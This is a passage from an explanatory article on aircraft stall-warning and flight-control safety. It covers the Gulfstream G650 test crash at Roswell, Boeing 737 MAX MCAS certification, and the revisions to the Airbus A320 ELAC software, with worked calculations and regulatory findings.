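But the target speed, V2, was too low for the aircraft to achieve. Gulfstream had chosen the lowest V2 the regulation allowed, 1.13 times the reference stall speed, and worked backwards from it to the speeds for raising the nose and lifting off. It had used this method on an earlier model, certified before the FAA redefined the stall speed, and did not check that the method still worked under the new definition. After the accident, the company recalculated V2 for the same conditions and got 150 knots.

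The right wheels left the runway at 09:33:50.3. The outer part of the right wing stalled 0.2 seconds later, and the shaker started at 09:33:52.2. Counting in seconds after 09:33, the lead time was:

lead = 50.5 − 52.2 = −1.7 seconds

The right wingtip touched the runway about 0.4 seconds after the shaker started.

Gulfstream's planned 0.8° margin would have been thin even if its stall estimate had been right. Between the stall and the warning, the angle of attack rose by about 0.7° per second. At that rate, the margin would have lasted 1.1 seconds, leaving almost no time for the aircraft to respond once the pilot had reacted. Earlier in the manoeuvre, the pitch rate peaked at 6° per second, at which the margin would have lasted about 0.13 seconds.

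Because the threshold was too high, the warning also stopped while the wing was still stalled. When the shaker started, the captain pushed the control column forward, and the angle of attack fell to about 11.5°. This was below the threshold, so the shaker stopped and the display showed the nose below its limit. The aircraft kept rolling to the right despite full left aileron and rudder, and the captain eventually pulled the column back. The NTSB called the crew's response understandable and thought it highly unlikely that any other control input at that late stage could have prevented the crash.

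### Two earlier rolls

Twice before, the G650 had rolled 8° to the right just after liftoff. Each time, the monitoring pilot pushed the column forward and the crew recovered without the airplane touching the ground.

The first roll happened on 16 November 2010, on flight 88, during a test to find the lowest speed at which the aircraft could lift off. The captain, who would later command the accident flight, had raised the nose 3° past the target. The test team blamed his handling and repeated the test immediately. At a briefing later that month, he showed colleagues that the angle of attack had peaked at 11.5°. This was below the 12.2° at which Gulfstream then expected the wing to stall, but no one at the briefing considered whether it had stalled early.

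On 14 March 2011, the aircraft rolled again on flight 132, during a simulated engine failure. While still in the cockpit, the pilots first thought it had stalled. The engineer leading the tests was also worried about a stall, but he noted that the angle of attack had reached only 11.5° and that he expected no stall below 13°. He and the senior test pilot concluded that the aircraft had rolled because it was flying slightly sideways and its yaw damper, which steadies the nose from side to side, was switched off.

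The engineer had used the estimated stall angle to dismiss evidence that the estimate was wrong. His figure of 13° was also higher than the 12.2° implied by the 2° reduction then in use, at flight 132's flap setting.

Gulfstream and the NTSB later found that the wing had stalled at 11.6° on flight 88 and at 11° on flight 132. In free air it would have stalled at 14.2° on both, so the reductions near the ground were about 2.6° and 3.2°. Using both flights, the NTSB estimated a maximum reduction of 3.5°. Subtracting this from the accident flight's free-air stall angle of 14.7° gives 11.2°, the angle at which the wing stalled. The exact match is partly luck, because the earlier flights used a different flap setting. But even the smallest reduction, 2.6°, puts the stall at 12.1°, below the shaker's threshold.

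Flying slightly sideways probably contributed. Gulfstream's later airflow simulations showed that the downwind wing stalls first in that condition, which helps explain why the right wing dropped, but flying sideways doesn't rule out a stall.

The shaker did not start on flight 132 because the angle of attack peaked at about 86 percent on Gulfstream's scale, and the shaker's threshold had been raised to 90 percent a week earlier. With a threshold of 85 percent, the shaker would probably have started around the moment of the stall. That would have been too late to help the crew, but it would have made it harder to believe that the aircraft had not been close to stalling.

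After the two rolls, the lead engineer lowered the target pitch for the next tests, partly to stay below the angles at which the aircraft had rolled, and told the crew to abandon a takeoff if the pitch reached 11° early on. But this limit was not on the test cards, and Gulfstream's pilots and engineers had different ideas about how long the pitch target and the limit applied. While the wheels are on the runway, pitch and angle of attack are practically equal, so the limit was only 0.2° below the angle at which the wing stalled.

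Gulfstream had thoroughly analysed similar rolls on two earlier aircraft programmes. In one, a wingtip hit the runway, and the other ended in a hard landing. The two G650 rolls caused no damage and got much less attention, but the company could have found the real stall angle from the recordings. NTSB chairman Deborah Hersman told reporters that the "two prior close calls should have prompted a yellow flag", according to AVweb.

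### Finding a late warning in recorded data

The investigation suggests a general procedure for finding late warnings before they cause an accident. The analyst first identifies when the hazard began, using evidence that does not depend on the warning or its threshold, such as an unexplained roll, a loss of lift or buffeting. If the analyst assumes that the hazard begins at the predicted stall angle, no recording can show that the prediction is wrong.

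The warning's calculated lead time depends on which event is taken as the onset of the stall. On the accident flight, a slow roll to the right began about two seconds before liftoff, while the wing was still working normally. The bank angle passed 10° about 1.8 seconds after liftoff, well into the stall. Using the start of the roll as the onset gives a lead time of about −3.9 seconds, and using the 10° bank gives about −0.1 seconds.

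Gulfstream's engineers used a simulator to time the stall more precisely. They calculated the forces and turning moments that a normally working wing should have produced, and compared them with those needed to explain the aircraft's motion. A large unexplained turning moment to the right appeared at 09:33:50.5, which gives the lead time of −1.7 seconds.

All the recordings must also share one clock. A clock error of 1.7 seconds could have made the stall and the warning look simultaneous. The Roswell investigators had a flight test recorder, a cockpit camera, a voice recorder and a weather station. Recordings can be aligned using an event that appears in several of them. For instance, when the co-pilot pulled the right engine to idle, the camera filmed his hand, the flight test recorder logged the lever's movement and the voice recorder picked up the word "chop" as he said it.

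The analyst then corrects the measurements for delay. If a sensor lags behind and the angle is rising steadily,

true angle = recorded angle + rate of rise × lag

When the angle of attack is rising at 4° per second, a lag of 0.2 seconds makes the reading 0.8° too low, which equals the whole margin Gulfstream believed it had. The aircraft's rotation can also distort the reading. On flight 88, correcting for pitch rate raised the recorded peak from 11.5° to 11.6°.

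The correction should not extend to the warning itself. A pilot can respond only once the column starts to shake, so any delay inside the warning system reduces the lead time.

If a recorder stores the shaker's state four times a second, the shaker may have started up to 0.25 seconds before the first sample that shows it running. When the calculated lead time is close to the required response time, the analyst should use the least favourable start time in that range.

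The next step is to calculate a lead time for every approach to the hazard, including those without a warning. Suppose the wing stalls at 3.0 seconds and the pilot recovers at 3.9 seconds without any warning. Any warning would have come after 3.9 seconds, so the lead time is less than −0.9 seconds.

Flights that come close to a stall without stalling are also useful, because they set a lower limit on the stall angle. Two takeoffs before the accident, the G650 reached an angle of attack of 10.3° without stalling. On the accident flight, with the same flap setting, it stalled at 11.2°. The stall angle in those conditions was therefore probably between the two, although small differences in height and bank angle also affect it.

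Finally, the analyst looks at the shortest lead times and the conditions in which they occurred. Many slow, gentle approaches to the stall can produce an acceptable average even when a few fast ones near the ground had no warning.

### Why flights without a warning must count

The data in the following table are invented. Each row is a flight in which the wing stalled, with times in seconds from when the pilot began to raise the nose. As in the earlier example, the pilot and aircraft together take 1.5 seconds to respond.

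| Flight | Where | Warning | Stall | Recovery | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High up | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| B | High up | 5.5 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| C | High up | 7.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| D | High up | 6.2 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| E | Near the runway | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 | −0.8 |
| F | Near the runway | None | 3.0 | 3.9 | Worse than −0.9 |
| G | Near the runway | None | 2.8 | 3.4 | Worse than −0.6 |

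An engineer who searches the records for shaker activations will find flights A to E. Their average lead time is 1.64 seconds, so the warning appears to pass. Flight E looks like an outlier, perhaps caused by clumsy piloting.

With flights F and G included, the average is at most 0.96 seconds, and the warning fails. Sorting the flights by height is more informative than averaging them, because it shows that the warning was early enough on all four flights high up and on none of the three near the runway.

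When a threshold is too high, the wing stalls first, and a pilot who lowers the nose quickly may never reach the threshold. A search for late shaker activations therefore tends to miss the flights with the best recoveries. Before the accident, such a search of the G650's data would have missed flight 132 for this reason, even though that flight was one of the clearest signs that the threshold was wrong.

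### The schedule and the management of the tests

Under the FAA's rules, Gulfstream had to certify the G650 by 28 September 2011 or meet newer requirements. It had also publicly promised certification by the third quarter of that year. Delays in developing the aircraft's systems had used up much of that time.

The FAA asked Gulfstream in July 2010 to adjust its schedule. On 31 March 2011, two days before the accident, the FAA refused a request to split up a set of stall speed tests and called the schedule "overly aggressive". One Gulfstream director told investigators that managers avoided extending the schedule because people would then relax and slow down.

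The NTSB concluded that the company lacked processes strong enough to counter schedule pressure. It thought this pressure probably contributed to the superficial explanations of the two rolls, and to the decision to keep adjusting the pilots' technique when the aircraft missed its target speeds. Gulfstream denied that schedule pressure had contributed to the accident, but accepted that an ambitious schedule might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions or point out odd behaviour by the aircraft.

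The engineer leading the takeoff tests planned them, ran them on board, analysed the results and wrote the reports. Gulfstream's test manual had assigned the analysis to separate staff, but the company had not updated the manual in more than 12 years and no longer followed it. The November tests of the lowest liftoff speed could have shown that the target speeds were too low. The engineer finished his draft report on them about a week before the crash, and the group responsible for the takeoff speeds did not review it until a month after the crash. No one had required the analysis to be complete before the next tests began.

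It was also no one's job to stop the tests. Five people followed the flights from a trailer beside the runway, but Gulfstream had not told any of them to compare the pitch with the 11° limit. One engineer in the trailer reported twice that the pitch looked high, but the team on board dismissed her remarks.

Changes to the warning also received no senior review. The vice president of flight operations co-chaired the board that had reviewed the test risks in October 2010. He learned only after the accident that engineers had changed both the shaker setting and the estimated effect of the ground. The board did not meet again after either roll.

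The late warning was only part of the cause. In its probable cause, the NTSB listed the failure to develop and validate the takeoff speeds first, then the team's persistent attempts to achieve them and the inadequate investigation of the earlier rolls. It noted that a manufacturer can test takeoffs safely without knowing the exact stall angle near the ground, as long as the speeds are right. At suitable speeds, the pilots would have had no reason to raise the nose so far, and the error in the warning threshold might have gone unnoticed.

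### What Gulfstream changed

Gulfstream accepted full responsibility for the accident and stopped its takeoff tests until December 2011. It now calculates takeoff speeds with a simulation of the whole manoeuvre, including the effect of the ground. It changed the takeoff technique so that pilots can pull less hard, and raised maximum takeoff thrust by 5 percent to offset part of the extra distance needed to reach higher takeoff speeds. Albright, a Gulfstream pilot who writes about flying, argues that only the extra thrust helped the aircraft meet its 6,000-foot target. He thinks the company might have decided to add thrust without losing an aircraft if someone on the team had objected to the missed speeds.

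Gulfstream also required the stick shaker and pitch limit indicator to be set at least 1° below the stall angle near the ground during these tests. Engineers at the test site now compare each takeoff with a simulation and suspend testing if they cannot promptly explain and correct a difference. The company appointed an aviation safety officer who reports to its president. The G650 received certification on 7 September 2012.

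Gulfstream also changed the stall warning on both production and test aircraft so that it continuously accounts for ground effect, which the old setting had ignored. The flight control computer uses height and Mach number (the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound) to calculate the angle at which the wing should stall near the ground. The warning threshold can then be lower near the runway without causing nuisance activations higher up. The warning therefore depends on a correct height measurement and on the stall angles in the software, and a later change to the wing could make those angles wrong again.

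## Boeing 737 MAX: an automatic nose-down function changed during development

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, one sensor gave a false angle of attack, which set off the captain's stick shaker around liftoff even though the aircraft was not close to a stall. After the crews retracted the flaps, the same false reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic function that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

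Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. During flight testing, it extended the function to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far, but left much of the safety analysis unchanged. That analysis assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted activation within seconds, but the accident crews needed longer than the design allowed.

### What the new engines changed

The MAX is the fourth generation of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are wider than those of the previous generation, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher to keep them clear of the ground. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings produce lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which pushes the nose up. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing discovered this effect at high angles of attack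 and medium Mach numbers during preliminary design.

A pilot who tightens a turn normally has to pull harder and harder on the control column. The nose-up push reduces the force needed, so the column can feel lighter just as the aircraft approaches its limits, and the pilot may pull too far. After the crashes, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, to review how the FAA had certified the flight controls. The panel concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the uncorrected design might have failed the rules on manoeuvring.

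MCAS corrected the feel of the column by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, nose-down, so that the pilot had to pull harder. The column itself moves the elevator, a hinged surface along the stabiliser's rear edge. Pilots normally use a motor to tilt the whole stabiliser for trim, meaning that they adjust it until they no longer have to hold a steady force on the column. JATR thought that no existing rule had been written with MCAS's use of the stabiliser in mind. A formal FAA review of this new use would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator.

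As delivered, MCAS activated only in manual flight, with the flaps fully retracted and the measured angle of attack above a threshold that varied with Mach number. Once the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS did not compare them, so one faulty sensor could trigger it.

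### The change during flight testing

Boeing already had a version of MCAS on a military tanker based on its 767. That version used a table containing only high-speed values to determine how far to move the stabiliser. The MAX version also began with only high-speed values, for use in tight, fast turns.

Flight tests then showed that the MAX had unacceptable stall characteristics at low speed with the flaps up. In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve these characteristics. It added low-speed values to the table, so MCAS could act in ordinary straight flight. It also raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6° to 2.5°, as Anchorage Daily News (2019) reported from the Indonesian investigation of the first crash.

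There was an aerodynamic reason for the larger movement. The push from a tilted stabiliser depends roughly on q, the pressure of the oncoming air:

nose-down effect ∝ q × stabiliser movement

The new limit of 2.5° was about 4.2 times the old limit of 0.6°. A 2.5° movement therefore has about the same effect as a 0.6° movement at twice the speed, where dynamic pressure (q) is four times as high. This may help explain why Boeing considered high speed the critical case and did not revise the safety assessment when it added the low-speed values.

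But the larger movement also lasts longer. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second, so 0.6° took 2.2 seconds and 2.5° took 9.3 seconds. The flight recorders on the two accident aircraft show that the first activations lasted about 10 and 9 seconds. If a pilot did nothing for ten seconds, the stabiliser would have moved 0.6° under the first design and 2.5° under the second.

JATR and the NTSB traced which analyses Boeing had repeated after the change.

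| Analysis | What Boeing did after extending MCAS to low speed |
|---|---|
| Severity rating for an unwanted activation | Had pilots re-evaluate it in a motion simulator, and kept the rating |
| System safety assessment | Left it at the high-speed version |
| Analysis of single and multiple failures | Left it at the high-speed version |
| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | Did not add the low-speed extension |
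| Human factors assessment under the current cockpit rule | Had not identified MCAS as needing one, before or after |

JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after the high-speed version. A footnote in the NTSB recommendations reports the simulator re-evaluation. Both can be true because pilots can judge that a failure feels no worse without anyone rewriting the analysis of what might cause it.

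The FAA was not in a good position to notice the changes to MCAS. In May 2012, Boeing showed it 482 slides about the new aircraft, but only two lines of text mentioned MCAS, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, as reported by Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing described MCAS as a modification of the existing speed trim system that would rarely activate. The FAA concentrated instead on the larger engines, the new spoilers and the landing gear, AIN (2020) reported. FAA staff involved in flight tests learned of the later changes to MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not, according to Courthouse News.

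Staffing probably contributed. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people at Boeing did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing.

### Stall protection or handling aid?

Boeing treated MCAS as a handling aid, meaning that it only made the control column feel right. But Boeing had extended it to low speed because of the way the aircraft stalled. If MCAS prevented or identified the stall, it did the same job as a stick pusher and had to meet stricter guidance.

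JATR could not rule out that MCAS was part of a stall protection system. In Boeing's flaps-up tests, the nose dropped as it should at a stall, but the panel thought MCAS had probably caused the drop by moving the stabiliser. The test pilots had also stopped pulling the column further back once the elevator feel shift, which makes the column heavier near a stall, came on. They may not have pulled hard enough to show that the drop was hard to stop, which the definition of a stall requires.

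MCAS would not have met the FAA's guidance that a single failure should not set off a stall identification system. The Hawker's stick pusher, by contrast, guards against this by requiring both of its computer channels to agree.

MCAS had to meet lower standards because it was classed as a handling aid. Boeing rated the loss of the function as "minor" and an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". A "major" failure may reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The two more severe ratings are "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determines how rare a failure must be and how closely the manufacturer must analyse it.

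Boeing did rate one MCAS failure as "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. To meet this figure, it counted a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope:

allowed probability of system failure = 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

The system itself could therefore fail a thousand times as often. JATR objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for showing that a system was reliable enough.

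Some evidence also supports Boeing's view. JATR had no concerns about the high-speed function when it worked normally, and its members saw nothing unsafe when they flew high-speed turns in a simulator without MCAS. Boeing later flew turns to about 2 g with the speed trim system off and found no unsafe behaviour. But its certification stall tests with the system off stopped one second after the stick shaker started, so they provide little evidence about a full stall.

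Michael Stumo, whose daughter died in the second crash, told the US Senate in June 2020 that the FAA still had not settled whether MCAS made the MAX handle like earlier aircraft or corrected an aerodynamic instability (Stumo, 2020, *Statement of Michael Stumo*). When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again that November, it said flight tests had shown the MAX to be stable with or without MCAS. This answers the question about instability, but it does not show that MCAS is only a handling aid, because a stable aircraft can still stall in a way that violates certification rules.

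### The four-second assumption

Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before they respond to a simulated malfunction, often one second to recognise it and three more to react. According to JATR, manufacturers seem to have turned this test delay into a design assumption that any pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. At 0.27° per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser by 1.08° in that time, and Boeing expected the pilot to overcome this easily.

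JATR found no study that supported these times. The three-second figure goes back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA experiment with working airline pilots had found much longer times, even when the pilots expected something to go wrong. Manufacturers had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

The Indonesian investigators found that both Lion Air crews who encountered the fault took about eight seconds to respond, according to Malaysiakini. The next table shows how far MCAS could move the stabiliser before the pilot responded, and how long the pilot would then have to hold the trim switch to reverse that movement. It assumes both versions of MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second, and uses the pilot's slower trim rate of 0.2° per second with the flaps up.

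| Delay before the pilot responds | Movement under the old limit | Movement under the new limit | Trimming needed to undo the new movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.6° | 0.8° | 4 s |
| 4 s | 0.6° | 1.1° | 5 s |
| 8 s | 0.6° | 2.2° | 11 s |
| 10 s | 0.6° | 2.5° | 12.5 s |

Under the old limit, MCAS stopped by itself before pilots were expected to respond, so their reaction time hardly mattered. Boeing's new limit let MCAS move the stabilizer twice as far if a pilot took eight seconds to respond instead of four, which made the aircraft depend on an assumption about pilots that nobody had validated.

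Repeated activations increased the danger if the crew did not fully trim the aircraft after each one. Boeing assumed that they would, and so concluded that several activations were no more dangerous than one. If a pilot holds the trim switch for only five seconds after a full activation of 2.5°, this removes 1° and leaves 1.5°. A second full activation then brings the total to 4°.

Boeing's simulator tests did not expose the problem. The engineers moved the stabiliser directly, as MCAS would, and watched how pilots responded. They did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots did not have to deal with the stick shaker or conflicting airspeed readings. The NTSB recommendations say that the tests covered the largest stabiliser movement MCAS could command, but AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says, citing the Indonesian investigators,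 that Boeing tested neither the full 2.5° movement nor repeated activations. Both could be right if the tests used the original 0.6° limit.

The failure analysis missed the danger of a single faulty sensor for a different reason. Boeing had considered only the worst combination of angle-of-attack failures, in which one sensor is lost and the other gives a false reading. It had already rated that case as catastrophic, so adding MCAS could not worsen the rating, and Boeing did not update the analysis. But a single false reading is much more likely than two failures at once, and MCAS had made it far more dangerous.

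### What the crews faced

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20° higher than its right one. As the nose came up for takeoff, the captain's stick shaker started, and his airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the co-pilot's. The crew asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds.

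The crew trimmed the nose back up, and five seconds later MCAS acted again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation, but not fully in the last few, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous day and landed safely. After several activations, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain disconnected the electric trim with two cutout switches, tried turning it back on, saw the problem return and left it off. The fault was survivable, but the crew took longer than four seconds to recognise it.

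The FAA responded to the crash with an emergency directive on 7 November 2018. In it, the FAA described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to use the existing runaway-stabiliser procedure, including the cutout switches, but did not change MCAS.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5°, 59.2° above the right sensor's. The crew also had a stick shaker, conflicting instruments and a general caution alert. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to trim back about 12 seconds after the movement started, but undid only part of it. After a second activation, the crew switched off the electric trim, much as the directive instructed, but the aircraft was still out of trim.

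With the electric trim off, the crew had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser. The force needed rises with speed and with how far out of trim the aircraft is. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce this force, so a pilot could have found the procedure easier in the simulator than in the aircraft. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, which suggests that the crew had switched it back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

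The faulty sensor had set off MCAS and the false warnings together, so the crews had to diagnose the problem while the warnings distracted them. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for this. It recommended that the FAA require Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that a failure could produce. It recommended the same reassessment for all other airliners whose safety assessments relied on immediate and correct action by the crew.

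KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian final report, also examines Lion Air's maintenance and its pilots' training. A workshop in Florida had supplied a faulty replacement sensor. Better maintenance might have prevented the first crash, but the design would still have depended on one sensor.

### How the revised function returned to service

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and kept it on the ground for 20 months. In its preliminary summary of the review, the FAA listed reliance on a single sensor and repeated commands among the safety issues. Boeing made three main changes to MCAS:

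- It compares both sensors. If they differ by 5.5° or more with the flaps retracted, MCAS does not activate.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high.
- It cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilot is unable to control the nose with the column alone.

The sensor readings on both accident flights differed by far more than 5.5°, so the new comparison would have kept MCAS off. If two sensors failed in the same way, the other changes would still limit the effect. Together, these changes make the aircraft depend much less on how quickly the pilots respond. MCAS is still unavailable when the sensors disagree, so the FAA needed flight tests with it switched off as well as on.

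In June 2019, FAA pilots used a simulator to test what would happen if a fault in a flight control computer moved the stabiliser, and found that recovery could take too long. In response, Boeing also redesigned the software so that the aircraft's two flight control computers check each other. The fault did not involve the angle-of-attack sensors, and the FAA might have missed it if it had tested only the revised MCAS.

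The FAA began its certification flights on 29 June 2020, with Boeing and agency officials supervising, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* (2020). Canadian and European authorities flew their own tests in August and September. Airline pilots with different levels of experience then tried the new procedures and training in a simulator near London, for a joint board of US, Canadian, European and Brazilian regulators. This tested the response-time assumption better than using only test pilots would have. The FAA also required MAX pilots to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft again. Before the crashes, it had accepted a short course without simulator training.

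The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, and Canada and the European Union followed in January 2021. Under the new MCAS logic, one faulty sensor can still shake the control column for a whole flight, so Canada and the European Union added a procedure that let pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. The European agency also temporarily prohibited some high-precision approaches and got Boeing to agree to make the aircraft more resistant to sensor failures in the longer term.

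### The changed product rule

The FAA certified the MAX as a modification of the 737 under the changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, which determines how much of a modified aircraft must meet current standards. By default, a change and the areas it affects must meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies for approval of the change. The manufacturer may use older rules if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the area in question, or if complying with the current rules would be impractical or add little to safety.

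The MAX therefore met a mixture of standards dating from 1967 onwards, with exceptions to about 40 regulations. For example, it met only parts of the current rule on cockpit alerts. Boeing argued that a different alerting system could confuse pilots who also flew the NG.

This argument has some merit. Pilots and mechanics already know the older design, and its parts have a service record that new ones lack. If every improvement meant certifying the whole aircraft again, manufacturers might make fewer of them. JATR agreed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rule and that it worked well for separate, self-contained changes.

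But many small changes can add up, and JATR found no criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety features. FAA guidance on when a change is large enough to need a new certificate dealt mainly with structure and did not count changes in software or in the crew's role. Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced NG pilots, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the co-pilot of the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

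The review required by the rule did not cover the angle-of-attack sensors, because Boeing had not changed them from the NG and MCAS did not affect them. But MCAS used their readings, so the same false reading that mainly caused misleading warnings on an NG could now move the stabiliser. To close this gap, JATR recommended extending reviews to the "areas affecting a change" and treating the whole aircraft as affected until the manufacturer shows otherwise.

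Applying newer rules might not have been enough to expose the problem. The MAX had to meet the latest version of the main rule on system safety, but the FAA had not updated that rule in line with expert recommendations from 2001, and JATR called the accompanying guidance "geriatric". The designer of an entirely new aircraft could also have used the unsupported reaction times. According to HSToday, a later inspector general's report similarly found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that limitations in FAA guidance and processes led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS.

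### The MAX 7, the MAX 10 and a third angle of attack

With two sensors, a computer can tell that one is wrong but not which one. Boeing's enhanced angle-of-attack system adds a calculated value as a third source. In still air with the wings level, one simple way to estimate the angle is

angle of attack ≈ pitch angle − climb angle

If the nose is 15° above the horizon and the aircraft is climbing at 5°, the estimated angle of attack is 10°. If one sensor reads 11° and the other 31°, the computer can reject the second and keep using the first, which should also prevent a false stick shaker warning. A practical system has to allow for wind and turns, so the calculation needs its own validation.

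Smaller and larger versions of the MAX waited years for certification. The FAA certified the smallest, the MAX 7, in August 2026 (Werner, 2026, *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification*) and the largest, the MAX 10, on 20 October. The MAX 10 is the first airliner certified under the full requirements of a law Congress passed in 2020, after the crashes, according to *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). The law requires manufacturers to document their safety assessments more fully and to evaluate human factors.

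Boeing's nearly 1,000 test flights for the MAX 10 included tests of the enhanced system, which the company plans to introduce across the MAX family. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the approval also triggers new safety requirements for the rest of the fleet. Congress set these requirements in 2022, when it gave Boeing more time to certify the two variants. Airlines have until October 2029, three years after the MAX 10's certification, to fit the aircraft they already fly with the enhanced system and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

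The Canadian airline WestJet is due to receive the first MAX 10 in 2027, according to *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* (Werner, 2026). European approval was still pending in early November 2026 but was expected soon, according to *Le 737 MAX 10 de Boeing ne fera pas de miracle* (Le Journal de l'Aviation, 2026).

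## Airbus A320 family: protection software revised, then withdrawn

On 28 November 2025, Airbus told airlines to replace the newest flight control software on thousands of A320-family aircraft with the previous version before their next flight. Airbus had introduced the new version, L104, to make a loss of control less likely. Four weeks before the instruction, a JetBlue A320 had pitched down by itself in cruise, injuring 22 people.

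The software runs in the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), and Airbus has revised it many times. Some revisions improved stall protection, and others corrected faults in earlier versions. Those corrections later determined which old version an airline could safely go back to.

### What the ELAC does

Each A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), made by the French company Thales. They turn the pilot's sidestick movements or autopilot commands into movements of the elevators and ailerons. They also apply the fly-by-wire limit on angle of attack. When the aircraft gets close to that limit, the sidestick commands an angle of attack directly.

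Flight tests of such a limit usually have two stages. Test pilots first stall the aircraft with the protection off, at each flap setting, to find the angle at which the wing stalls. They then turn the protection on and pull the stick fully back, at first gently and later abruptly and in turns. The angle of attack tends to overshoot the limit briefly in abrupt manoeuvres, so engineers adjust the software until

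maximum angle in software + overshoot + sensor error < stall angle

If a wing stalls at 16°, an abrupt pull overshoots the maximum by 1.5°, and the sensors may read 0.5° low, the maximum has to be below 14°. Setting it much lower would force the aircraft to fly its approaches faster.

The overshoot depends on how the aircraft is loaded. Moving the centre of gravity back makes it less stable in pitch, so the same elevator movement raises the nose further. If the overshoot grew to 3° with a maximum of 13.5°, the true angle could reach 17° and the wing would stall. The tuning is therefore valid only for the loadings, flap settings and manoeuvres that the engineers checked.

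### Perpignan, 2008: two sensors that agreed

The A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, so its computers can reject one whose reading differs from the other two. This does not help if two sensors fail in the same way. If two are stuck at 4° while the third correctly shows 15°, a majority vote gives 4°.

On 27 November 2008, an A320 of XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan, in southern France, to have its systems checked before it went back to its owner, Air New Zealand. Technicians had rinsed the aircraft without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of them and froze at altitude, according to AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010). France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that both sensors stopped moving while the aircraft was in level flight at about 32,000 feet.

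The crew had to shorten the flight because they could not do all the checks in general airspace. During the approach, they decided to test the low-speed protection at about 4,000 feet. The test involves slowing the aircraft until the protection activates, but the two blocked sensors gave matching readings and the protection did not work. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

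The BEA mainly blamed the improvised test. Like the Hawker crews, the A320 crew were relying on the device they were testing. They had a document listing the minimum speeds to expect, but the BEA noted that they did not call these speeds out. A pilot watching for the listed speed could have ended the test when the aircraft reached it, whether or not the protection had acted. In its account of the BEA report, the Flight Safety Foundation adds that the crew lacked training and experience in such check flights and that the low altitude was also a problem.

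### Software that looks for blocked sensors

Blocked sensors can also trigger the protection when there is no danger. If two of them stick at a high angle, the computers push the nose down to prevent a stall that is not happening. After an incident on an A321, EASA warned in 2014 that the nose could keep going down even with the sidestick fully back, according to AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014).

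Regulators first changed the flight manuals and then required new software. In a 2016 rule summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation, the FAA required ELAC standard (numbered software version) L97+, which is better at detecting blocked sensors, including several at once. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) then required L99, which further improved the monitoring on aircraft with the original engines and added flight control functions for the A320neo family, which has newer engines.

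The FAA explained both rules by the risk of unwanted activation, so the new monitoring does not appear to be a response to Perpignan, where the protection had failed to act. Better detection of blocked sensors should help with both problems, as long as the crew learns that the protection is unavailable.

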